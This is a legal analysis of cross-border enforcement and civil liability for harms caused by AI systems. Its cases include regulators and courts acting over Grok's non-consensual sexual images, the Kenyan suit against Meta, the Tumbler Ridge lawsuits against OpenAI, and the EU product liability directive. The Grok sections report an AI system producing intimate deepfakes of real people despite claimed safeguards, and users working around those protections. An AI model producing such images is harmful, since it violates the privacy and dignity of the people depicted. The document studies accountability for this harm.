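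Virginia's attorney general alleges that people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The company told reporters in November that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It also said that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and it has sued some of them.

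### Which authority pursued which company

India's technology ministry was among the first to act. On 2 January it gave X 72 hours to report on what it had done about the images. Italy's data protection authority warned on 8 January that making such images could seriously violate the GDPR and could also be a crime. The main investigations and lawsuits followed.

| Authority | Target | Law | First formal step | Latest reported position |
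|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | XIUC | Online Safety Act | 12 January 2026 | Open in October, now limited to illegal content |
| California's attorney general | xAI | State law | 14 January 2026 | Cease-and-desist letter, 16 January |
| European Commission | X | Digital Services Act | 26 January 2026 | Pending in December |
| Information Commissioner's Office, UK | X and xAI | UK data protection law | 3 February 2026 | Investigation opened, no known decision |
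| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | XIUC | GDPR | 17 February 2026 | Inquiry opened, no known decision |
| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | SpaceX, X, xAI under its new name and others | State consumer protection laws | 23 November 2026 | Lawsuits just filed |

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok without waiting for an investigation. Indonesia acted on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within a week. A government can block a service without identifying which company in the group is responsible or having any power over that company, because it gives its orders to domestic internet providers. All three countries had restored access by early February, after the company promised safeguards.

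Blocking Grok was by far the fastest response, and it gave the company an immediate reason to negotiate, though a country with few users would have less leverage. It also cut off people who used Grok lawfully, left the existing images in circulation and did not settle whether anyone had broken the law.

In the United States, the attorney general of California, where xAI is based, quickly demanded that the company stop. Virginia and Oregon sued ten months later. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection act. It alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, left out protections that most major AI developers use and promoted a "spicy mode" that produced nudity. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Both states are suing over harm to their own consumers, so neither case covers victims in Britain or Indonesia.

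### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not Grok's own app

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. It investigated XIUC, the Irish company, because XIUC provides X to people in the UK. Ofcom set out to determine whether XIUC had assessed the risk of illegal images on the platform, taken steps to keep users from seeing them and removed them quickly.

xAI provides the separate Grok app and website, and here Ofcom ran into the Act's definitions. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if it has these features:

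- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- it does not search several websites or databases for its answers;
- it cannot generate pornography.

Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover most images the chatbot makes without searching the internet. It covers only those that users can share with other users of the service and those that are pornographic. For pornographic images, the company must use age checks to keep children out, which does not protect the woman depicted. Ofcom therefore concluded that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It continued to question xAI and considered a separate investigation into the company's age checks.

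The same request could thus have different legal consequences depending on whether a user typed it on X or in Grok's own app. Ofcom could ask what X had done to prevent Grok from undressing someone in an image on X, but not in the app, although the model, the victim and the injury to her privacy might be the same. Since 6 February it has been a criminal offence in the UK to create such an image or ask for one, but that law is aimed at the person who typed the request, who may be anonymous or abroad.

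By October, Ofcom had narrowed the case further. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some pornography on X had been visible to users who had not proved their age. The fault was unrelated to the ways of accessing Grok that had prompted the investigation, and XIUC fixed it immediately. Ofcom then set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. The investigation still covers intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material.

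If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that XIUC broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company reply. It can then impose a fine of up to 18 million pounds or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw, or to make internet providers block the site. Ofcom planned another update before the end of 2026.

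### The data protection inquiries

Data protection law covers some of what the Online Safety Act misses. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data whether the altered version appears on X or only on one man's screen, so Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could investigate both X and xAI. Its inquiry covers both the development and the deployment of Grok, including whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. No other investigation in the table covers both stages as clearly.

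The Irish inquiry is also about personal data but has a different target. The Data Protection Commission's statement names XIUC, although Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, which quotes the statement, describes the inquiry as an investigation into whether xAI had used personal data lawfully. The Commission is examining whether XIUC followed the GDPR's basic principles, had a lawful reason to use the data, designed the service to protect privacy and assessed the risks beforehand. It had already opened an inquiry in April 2025 into XIUC's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, so Ireland has separate cases about Grok's training data and its output.

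Ireland leads because XIUC is in Dublin. But in the European Data Protection Board's view, Ireland can lead only if XIUC made the important decisions about personal data. If the inquiry found that xAI made them in California, Ireland's lead could be challenged, and other national authorities could argue that they were free to bring their own cases.

### When the Commission takes over

The Digital Services Act divides enforcement differently, between national regulators and the European Commission. An ordinary platform answers to the Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator in the member state where it has its main establishment. For X, this is the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. But X also counts as a "very large online platform", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such platforms have extra duties, above all to assess and reduce "systemic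 risks" such as the spread of illegal content. Only the Commission can enforce these extra duties.

The Commission and the Irish regulator can both enforce the platform's other duties under the Act. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, the Irish regulator can no longer enforce the Act against the breaches suspected in that case.

The European Commission opened its Grok case on 26 January. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions in the EU, including violence against women and harm to people's mental health. It is also examining whether X sent it a special risk report before introducing functions that would critically change the platform's risks. The Commission stated that these risks "seem to have materialised", but it has not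 yet made a finding.

National authorities lose only their powers under the Digital Services Act. Coimisiún na Meán is supporting the Commission's case, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. On 8 September, it also opened its own investigation into X's age checks. Coimisiún na Meán's *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026) describes this as the first formal investigation under Ireland's Online Safety Code, which is separate from the Digital Services Act. Criminal prosecutors and civil courts also keep their powers. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, and the Amsterdam District Court heard a civil case over the images.

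### The same question asked four times

Ofcom, the ICO, the Commission and the Irish Data Protection Commission are asking much the same question about what the company did to address the danger before it let millions of people alter photographs with Grok. Ofcom is looking for an assessment of illegal content, the Commission for an assessment of systemic risks, and the Irish regulator for an assessment of risks to personal data. The ICO is asking what safeguards were in place. XIUC may have to give similar documents to several authorities, each of which must follow its own procedure before making a decision.

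Separate investigations are wasteful, but a single investigation under any one of these laws would have missed something. Ofcom can't deal with images made in Grok's own app, the Irish inquiry names only XIUC, and the Digital Services Act case is about X as a platform. It would have helped if the authorities had shared evidence and divided the questions between them. Ofcom and the ICO reported working closely together, but the law can restrict sharing. The European Union's July amendments to the AI Act allow information obtained under that Act to be used to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

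Identifying the right company also takes work. In its earlier Digital Services Act decision on X, the European Commission (2026) spent a whole chapter determining who "the provider of X in the Union" was, covering its initial position, the company's arguments and later developments. If this can be disputed for a famous platform with an office in Dublin, identifying the company behind a small app whose owner changes its name will be harder.

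The most serious gap was in X's own risk reports. The Digital Services Act relies on very large platforms to identify their own risks every year so that regulators can check the results. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the platform. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that it had the risk under control and rated it low.

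Vergnolle, who studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X, argues that X had to include Grok in its report. Grok comes in three variants, and she considers it either part of X's own service or a related system. X might object that Grok is xAI's product, and the Commission has not yet ruled on the question. Vergnolle's reading seems the better one for the version of Grok that replied to posts on X, because the danger came from combining an image generator with a public platform, but it is less obviously right for the separate app.

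If the Commission accepted the narrower reading, a company could take a product out of its risk reports by giving it to a sister company. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define clearly what counts as a related system. She also warns that weak enforcement here, where much of the material is plainly illegal, would be a bad sign for enforcement on harder subjects such as disinformation.

### The EU ban on undressing tools

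The EU changed the law while the Grok case was still open. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, as part of a wider package of amendments, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

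For providers, the ban covers any system that the provider intends for making such material, such as the typical undressing app. It also covers a general image tool if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent them. Filtering requests and results, limiting use and detecting abuse can count as such steps. The provider must also respond when people find ways around them. The rule for general tools could apply to a product like Grok, whose makers say that they forbid such images. Open-source systems are not exempt.

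The ban covers only realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It generally doesn't cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini if those parts are covered, though the Center for Countering Digital Hate would have included such a picture in its count of 3 million images.

The amendments also divide supervision between the Commission and national authorities. The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises AI built into a very large platform and AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. It should therefore supervise both Grok on X and the standalone Grok app in the EU, which should avoid the split that hampered Ofcom. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a small undressing app that runs on another company's model. They can ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, and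 the Office must tell them within four months whether it will and, if not, why.

For AI inside a very large platform, however, the amendments make the platform's risk assessments under the Digital Services Act the starting point for oversight. X never assessed Grok in its reports. The AI Office can still investigate a breach afterwards, but it may learn little beforehand if a platform leaves its chatbot out of the assessments.

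It is also unclear how far the ban applies to individuals. Stanciuc writes that it covers anyone who uses an app to make such images. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a man who makes such an image of a neighbour at home is probably outside the ban, though he may be committing a crime under national law. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, may settle the question. The January 2026 images predate the ban, so the Commission must judge them under the Digital Services Act.

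Anyone can complain to the authorities about a banned system or go to court, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* explains. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how such apps reach people through their services. This is a sensible way to deal with foreign providers that have no European office. The Commission already has power over the app stores and search engines, and an app that disappears from them loses many of its customers even if nobody finds its owner.

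Websites are harder to remove. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the law, but a site whose operators hide abroad has little reason to shut down until an authority finds the operators or cuts off the site's visitors or payments.

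## In which country can victims sue, and whose law applies?

A person harmed by a foreign company's AI system may be able to sue in their own country, in the company's country or, occasionally, in a third country where the company did some of the work. Courts in Amsterdam and Nairobi have agreed to hear cases against American companies. The Amsterdam court relied mainly on harm to people in the Netherlands, and the Nairobi court on decisions that content moderators had allegedly made in Kenya. American courts have the clearest jurisdiction over American developers, but a developer can ask them to send a foreign victim's case to the country where the harm occurred.

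Before a court looks into what happened, it must decide whether it has jurisdiction over the defendant and the claim, and which country's law applies. The choice of law can settle the outcome, because countries differ on whether victims must prove fault, how long they have to sue and how much money they can recover.

### Which European court may hear the case

In the EU, the Brussels I bis Regulation determines which member state's courts may hear most civil cases. A claimant can normally sue a company in the member state where it is domiciled. For a tort, meaning a wrong that does not arise from a contract, Article 7(2) adds the courts of the place where the harmful event occurred or may occur. The EU's Court of Justice has held since 1976 that this covers both the place of the damage and the place of the act that caused it, and that the claimant may choose between them.

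Article 7(2) applies only to defendants domiciled in the EU. The man in Lisbon who took a dangerous dose of medicine on the advice of a Seoul company's app, built on a Toronto company's model, could not use it against either company. Portugal's own rules would decide whether its courts could hear his tort claim. If the app maker were in Dublin, he could sue it in Lisbon under Article 7(2).

Two other rules apply to companies outside the EU. Under Article 18 of Brussels I bis, consumers can sue at home over a contract with a business that directs its activities to their country, and terms of service agreed in advance generally can't remove this right. The man in Lisbon could probably use this rule against the Seoul company, whose terms he accepted, but he has no contract with the Toronto company. Article 79(2) of the GDPR lets people sue a company that misused their personal data either where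 the company has an establishment or in the EU country where they live. They can sue at home even if the company has no European office, provided the GDPR applies to it.

### Which country's law the court applies

Courts in almost every EU country choose the law for torts under the Rome II Regulation. It covers defendants from anywhere.

Under Article 4 of the EU's Rome II Regulation, courts generally apply the law of the country where the direct damage occurs. It doesn't matter where the company designed its system or where indirect effects occur, such as a loss of income for the victim's relatives. If the victim and the company are based in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A judge may also apply the law of another country that has a manifestly closer connection to the case.

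Article 5 contains a special rule for damage caused by products. Unless the two sides are based in the same country, the judge applies the law of the first of these countries in which someone marketed the product:

- the country where the victim lived when the damage occurred;
- the country where the victim acquired the product;
- the country where the damage occurred.

The law of the company's own country applies instead if the company could not reasonably have foreseen that anyone would market the product, or one of the same type, in the other country. The Toronto company might argue this if it did not know that the Seoul company offered its app in Portugal, but a developer that sells access to its model worldwide would struggle to persuade a judge.

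Under Article 14, the two sides may agree on a different law after the event. Businesses may also agree on one beforehand.

Rome II excludes claims over privacy and personality rights, including defamation. The exclusion covers some of the most typical AI harms, such as a fake nude picture or a chatbot's false statement that someone committed a crime. For these claims, national courts use their own country's rules to choose the law. Dutch law applies Rome II anyway, but other member states may not.

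Pathak (2026), in *Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets*, imagines a French citizen defamed by a deepfake from an AI system that was trained in the United States, hosted on a Chinese platform and used by someone in India. A French judge would have French rules for choosing a law, so Pathak goes too far in arguing that no country's law currently governs liability. But courts in the four countries might choose different laws, so the victim's rights could depend on where she sued.

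### How the Amsterdam court reached three companies

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI, X Corp. and XIUC over the sexual images people had made with Grok. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. Offlimits sent its first demand on 4 February 2026, and the judge ruled seven weeks later, on 26 March. No regulator investigating Grok is known to have reached a final decision by December.

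Offlimits did not have to name any victims. Dutch law allows a foundation to sue in the public interest if the suit fits its statutes and the foundation meets certain safeguards. The judge applied a lighter version of those safeguards, partly because Offlimits was not asking for damages.

The foundation Offlimits made two kinds of claim. It argued that pictures that undress real people without their consent are an unlawful use of personal data under the GDPR. For child sexual abuse material, it relied on Dutch tort law, because such an image may show a child who does not exist, and then there may be no personal data to protect. The Amsterdam District Court had to find a ground of jurisdiction for each kind of claim against each of the three defendants, which made six combinations.

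| Defendant | Undressing images of real people | Child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|
| XIUC, Dublin | GDPR, Article 79(2) | Brussels I bis, Article 7(2) |
| xAI, Palo Alto | GDPR, Article 79(2) | Dutch rule on connected claims |
| X Corp., Bastrop (Texas) | Dutch rule on connected claims | Dutch rule on connected claims, but the judge refused the order |

The GDPR ground for jurisdiction requires a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The judge identified the controllers from the companies' own privacy policies. X's policy names XIUC as the controller for users who live in the Netherlands, and xAI's European policy names xAI itself.

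Brussels I bis covered the second claim against XIUC because XIUC is an Irish company and the alleged damage occurred in the Netherlands. It could not cover the American companies, so for them the judge used Article 7 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, which allows a court to hear closely connected claims together when that is efficient. Offlimits had made the same claims on the same legal grounds against all three companies. The court had jurisdiction over X Corp. only because of the claims against its sister companies, so a claimant who sued X Corp. alone would have needed another basis.

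One step in the court's reasoning looks weak. Article 79(2) of the GDPR depends on where the "data subject" lives, and the judgment names Offlimits, a foundation, as the data subject. The GDPR defines a data subject as a human being. The Dutch original (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026) has the same wording, so this is not a translation error. Another court could reach the same result by looking at where the victims live, but a defendant would have grounds to contest jurisdiction.

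Deciding which law applied was easier. The GDPR applied directly to the undressing images. For the tort claims, the judge applied Rome II and treated both sides' reliance on Dutch law as a choice of that law under Article 14. He therefore did not have to decide where the damage occurred under Article 4, or whether an image generator is a product under Article 5. The ruling is of little help to a victim whose opponent argues that Californian law applies.

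### The defence that users make the images

The companies argued that users generate the pictures and merely use Grok as a tool. The judge said this did not prevent an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something), because xAI was an intermediary that controls what Grok can do and was therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images. The judge did not need to decide whether the companies were liable for the images alongside the users. A victim seeking damages would still have to persuade a court that they were.

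The companies also said that their safeguards already made such images impossible, but told the court that nobody could guarantee full compliance. On 9 March their lawyers wrote to Offlimits denying that Grok still allowed intimate images of real people without their consent. That same day, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. The companies later repeated the foundation's requests and reported that Grok on X refused them. The judge decided that this was not enough to remove the doubt about the safeguards.

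Jahangir connects the ruling with *Russmedia*, a December 2025 judgment about a website that hosted an anonymous user's advertisement. The EU's Court of Justice held that the website's operator shared responsibility under the GDPR for sensitive personal data in its users' posts. The case for holding xAI responsible is stronger, because Grok produces the image itself. However, the Amsterdam judgment does not cite *Russmedia*.

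### Why the order against X Corp. is narrower

The judge banned xAI from generating or distributing images that undress residents of the Netherlands without their express consent. He also banned it from making or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. XIUC may not offer Grok on X while xAI is breaking either ban. X Corp. may not offer it while xAI is breaking the first ban. Each company faces a penalty of 100,000 euros a day, up to 10 million euros.

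In paragraph 4.24 of the judgment, the judge distinguishes undressing images of people in the Netherlands from images of fictional children. X Corp. runs the platform outside Europe and offers no services in the Netherlands. If it helps spread an undressing image of a woman in Utrecht among users in Texas, she still suffers the damage at home, which connects the case to the Dutch court. An image of a fictional child that circulates only in Texas has no victim in the Netherlands, so the judge concluded that he had no jurisdiction over that part of the claim against X Corp.

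This is hard to reconcile with his earlier finding that the rule on connected claims gave him jurisdiction over both claims against X Corp. He may have meant that he could hear the second claim but could not make an order about conduct with no effect in the Netherlands, though he did not explain this in the judgment.

The ban on xAI also covers only people living in the Netherlands. Offlimits had asked for a ban that covered at least those people, and the judge granted that minimum. The order does not protect a woman living in Brazil if a man in Amsterdam uses Grok to generate an image of her undressed.

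The effect abroad could still be large. Offlimits (2026) argues that Grok may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world because it does not check where the people in the pictures live. The order does not require this, since xAI could comply by blocking only images of Dutch residents. But a photograph rarely shows where someone lives, so Offlimits is probably right in practice about undressing images. The order's ban on child sexual abuse material covers only conduct in the Netherlands.

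This was an interim ruling in proceedings for urgent cases, and a court that hears the full case may decide differently. The normal deadline for an appeal is four weeks, but no appeal is publicly known, and Golunova (2026) does not mention one in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*.

### Why a Kenyan court took a case about Ethiopia

In December 2022, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan legal organisation, the Katiba Institute, sued Meta in the High Court of Kenya. They allege that Facebook's ranking algorithm promoted hateful posts during the war in northern Ethiopia and that Meta failed to remove them. One of the Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg, says such posts led to his father's murder in 2021. The other, Fisseha Tekle, investigated abuses for Amnesty International and received death threats on Facebook, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over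 Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. The claimants want Meta to demote viral hate, hire enough qualified moderators and set up a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims.

This two-country incident involves an American company's algorithm and alleged harm mostly in Ethiopia. Kenya matters because a contractor's moderators in Nairobi reviewed posts from much of sub-Saharan Africa.

In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Meta asked the High Court of Kenya to strike out the case. It argued that the Kenyan constitution does not apply to events in Ethiopia, that it has no employees or equipment in Kenya, and that its contractor there stopped moderating for it in March 2023. It also cited Facebook's terms of service, which require disputes to be heard in California courts. The claimants replied that the case was about human rights, not a contract, and that the failure to remove the posts had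 happened in Nairobi. Tekle also lives in Kenya.

On 3 April 2025 the judge rejected Meta's application to strike out the case, because striking out is a last resort in Kenyan law and the two sides disagreed about basic facts that only a trial could settle. He held that the court could consider acts or omissions of moderators in Kenya that may have affected human rights outside Kenya. He also referred the case for hearing by a bench of at least three judges.

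The Dutch ruling based jurisdiction mainly on where the damage occurred, and the Kenyan ruling on where the company, or people working for it, allegedly failed to act. European law would recognise both connections under Article 7(2) if the defendant were domiciled in the EU. The Kenyan approach helps victims who can't safely sue in the country where they were harmed, but it depends on where a company puts its staff. Meta decided to close the Nairobi moderation centre in January 2023. That doesn't change where the earlier failures allegedly happened, but a victim of a later post might have no link to Kenya.

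The ruling establishes very little about Meta's responsibility. The judge did not find that moderators in Nairobi had handled the posts about Meareg's father, or that the algorithm had contributed to his death.

According to Nothias, the case was still ongoing in spring 2026, more than three years after it began. Some of the delay came from formally delivering the court papers to Meta. The claimants could not find an address for the company in Kenya, so in April 2023 the court let them serve it in California.

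Meta has also lost arguments about jurisdiction in two Kenyan lawsuits over the moderators' working conditions. In one, the employment court relied partly on Meta offering its products to Kenyans and earning advertising revenue in Kenya. That connection would remain if an office closed, and plaintiffs could rely on it in many more countries.

### Suing an American developer at home

A court in California can hear almost any civil claim against a company that is incorporated or has its main office in the state, wherever the harm occurred. A foreign victim who sues a developer there does not have to show that it targeted her country. If she wins, the court can enforce the judgment against the developer's money.

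She also gains access to evidence, because each side in an American civil case can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial. For a victim who has only her own copy of a conversation, this may be the best chance to see the developer's records.

The main risk is that a judge will dismiss the case in favour of a foreign court, under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*. A judge who has jurisdiction may still decline a case if another country's courts are available and much better placed to hear it. The leading case is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1981. A small plane had crashed in Scotland, killing the Scottish people aboard, and their representatives sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller. The court upheld the dismissal, holding that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight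 than an American's, and that the less generous Scottish law did not by itself make dismissal improper.

The developer may also claim immunity. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If Meareg had sued in California, Meta could have argued that Facebook's users wrote the posts. A chatbot developer has a weaker argument because its own system composes the answers, but lawyers disagree about how far the immunity extends.

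Terms of service can also restrict where a user may sue, if the user agreed to them. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send a Grok user's privacy lawsuit to Texas, even though xAI's terms required it. The sign-up and chat screens did not display the terms conspicuously enough, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. Victims who never used the product have normally not agreed to its terms.

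### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had earlier closed her ChatGPT account, but she had opened a second one. Fortune (2026) reports that the company said it had considered alerting the police but did not. The harm was in Canada, and OpenAI, a US company, is both developer and deployer, so the lawsuits involve two countries. No court has found that ChatGPT contributed to the shooting.

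The parents of a badly wounded girl first sued in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in March. In April the claimants filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco, alleging negligence and a defective product, according to Michigan Public (2026). GX94 Radio reports that, according to their law firm, they chose California partly because of limits on damages for pain. Canada's Supreme Court has capped such damages since 1978. The cap could still apply in California, because the state's choice-of-law rules could lead the judge to apply British Columbia law.

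According to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), people who had been present at the shooting, including students, filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

OpenAI asked the American court to send the cases to Canada. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company argued that the police officers, mental health workers, school officials and victims are in British Columbia, and that a Californian court can't compel them to give evidence. It also argued that Canadian courts should judge the part Canadian institutions played. These are serious arguments in a case about why the shooting happened, but they are weaker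 on what OpenAI's staff knew and why they did not call the police, since that evidence is presumably in California.

Mall (2026), in *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, reported on 21 September that the government of British Columbia was itself taking legal action in California. The province's choice of an American court makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that British Columbia's interests require a trial in British Columbia, but it does not make the witnesses easier to summon.

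The cases were still before American federal courts on 7 December, when OpenAI asked for their dismissal, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. A few days earlier, a judge had refused to keep all her conversations secret and allowed only narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Once the logs are public, outsiders will be able to check how both sides have described them.

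### When the claim is about training

OpenAI has made the opposite argument in Ontario, where Canadian news publishers are suing it for copyright infringement. It said that its companies are American and should not have to defend themselves in Canada. The judge disagreed and, according to Mondaq, cited OpenAI's alleged copying from Canadian websites and its commercial offers in Ontario. Ontario's highest court let the case continue in November 2026.

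The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because OpenAI built its models mainly in the United States, while most witnesses to the shooting are in Canada. Still, a company that can credibly argue in each case that the trial belongs in the other country can spend months or years disputing where to hold it.

Meta had more success with a similar argument eleven days later. Canada's Federal Court struck out a lawsuit by four authors because Meta had copied their books and trained its Llama model in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). Related lawsuits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec. Copyright is a national right, so whether a Canadian author has any claim under Canadian law can depend on where the copying happened. The place of training should matter much less for a person injured by a chatbot's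 answer, because her complaint is about what the system did to her in her own country.

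## Who in the supply chain is liable when developer and deployer are both abroad?

The developer and the deployer can both be liable for the same injury. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a victim may be able to claim her whole loss from either the company that offered the AI system or the company that built the model inside it. If neither can pay, she can sometimes claim from a firm in the EU that imported the product or represents its maker. But an app downloaded directly from a foreign company often has no importer, so someone harmed by a foreign chatbot may have fewer companies to sue than someone harmed by an imported physical product.

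### Fault, defect and contract

In a fault claim, which English lawyers call negligence, the victim must show that the company was careless, for example by releasing a medical chatbot without testing it. In a product liability claim, she must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the company was careless. In a contract claim, she must show that the company broke a promise to her.

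Victims normally have no contract with the developer, so a claim against it usually has to rest on fault or on product liability.

### The companies a victim can pursue

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text had 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May). The old rules still cover earlier products, although a substantial update can make an old product count as new.

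Software now counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on the user's device or over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on a system someone else built, so many deployers are manufacturers too. If FoloToy's bear had injured a child in Belgium under these rules, FoloToy would have been the manufacturer and OpenAI would have been the maker of a component.

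| Who | When liable | In the case of a foreign chatbot app |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The product is defective | The app company |
| Component maker | The component made the product defective, and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to it | The model developer |
| Importer | The manufacturer or component maker is outside the EU | Probably nobody, if users download the app from abroad |
| Authorised representative | The manufacturer or component maker is outside the EU | Whoever represents either company in the EU, if anyone does |
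| Fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse that packs and posts goods | There is no importer or representative in the EU | Nobody, because there is nothing to pack |
| Distributor | It fails, within a month of the victim's request, to name a liable company in the EU or its own supplier | A company that resells the app |
| Online platform | The same, and only if an average consumer would think the platform was the seller or controlled the seller | An app store, in some cases |

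Only the last three parties are fallbacks. A victim can sue the manufacturer, component maker, importer and representative at the same time, and each can be liable for the full amount.

The list of liable parties includes importers and representatives so that the victim has someone in the EU to collect from, since a claim against a manufacturer outside the EU may be worthless. The EU added fulfilment providers because they now do much of an importer's work for foreign sellers. The rule for distributors gives them a strong reason to name their suppliers.

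These rules work better for toys than for apps, because imported toys usually pass through a European importer or warehouse, whereas a foreign company can put an app on the EU market directly. The best party to sue in Europe may be the representative that the AI Act requires many foreign model developers to appoint. The directive's preamble refers to representatives appointed under EU product safety law, and a court would have to decide whether that includes those appointed under the AI Act. Even if it does, the representative could be a small firm with little money.

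Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software as well as in the rest of the product. Under these rules, a Chai user could have claimed compensation from Chai for a defect in GPT-J, but probably not from EleutherAI.

### Proving that a chatbot was defective

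A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so a chatbot's notice that it does not give medical advice would not by itself decide whether the chatbot is defective.

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union's directive makes this easier. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The presumption matters most with foreign companies, which might otherwise ignore the order. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and she does not have to explain how the AI works.

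The model developer has a strong defence of its own. It escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or from instructions the app company gave it. It would probably point to the app company's prompts and filter settings. The developer must prove this, so it could lose the defence if the app company has gone out of business and deleted its records.

It is less clear whether a false answer is a defect. According to the preamble to the EU directive, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that wrong health advice did not make a printed newspaper defective. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are also information. The better view is that a chatbot differs from a newspaper because it composes the advice itself instead of only carrying an author's advice. The preamble also makes manufacturers liable for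 harmful behaviour that a product develops unexpectedly. No court has yet settled the point under the new directive.

### Which harms the directive covers

Only human beings can claim, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work.

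National law determines how to calculate compensation and whether to include pain and suffering, but it can't cap a company's liability. Victims have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

The directive does not cover pure financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination by themselves. A woman whose photo was altered with Grok to show her undressed could not claim under the directive for the violation of her privacy, though she might be able to claim if it caused a recognised psychiatric illness. Someone wrongly refused a loan because of a foreign credit model would get no compensation under the directive.

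### Which countries have adopted the rules

Each member state must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve states, including Belgium, had draft laws, and another seven had taken only first steps. The law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

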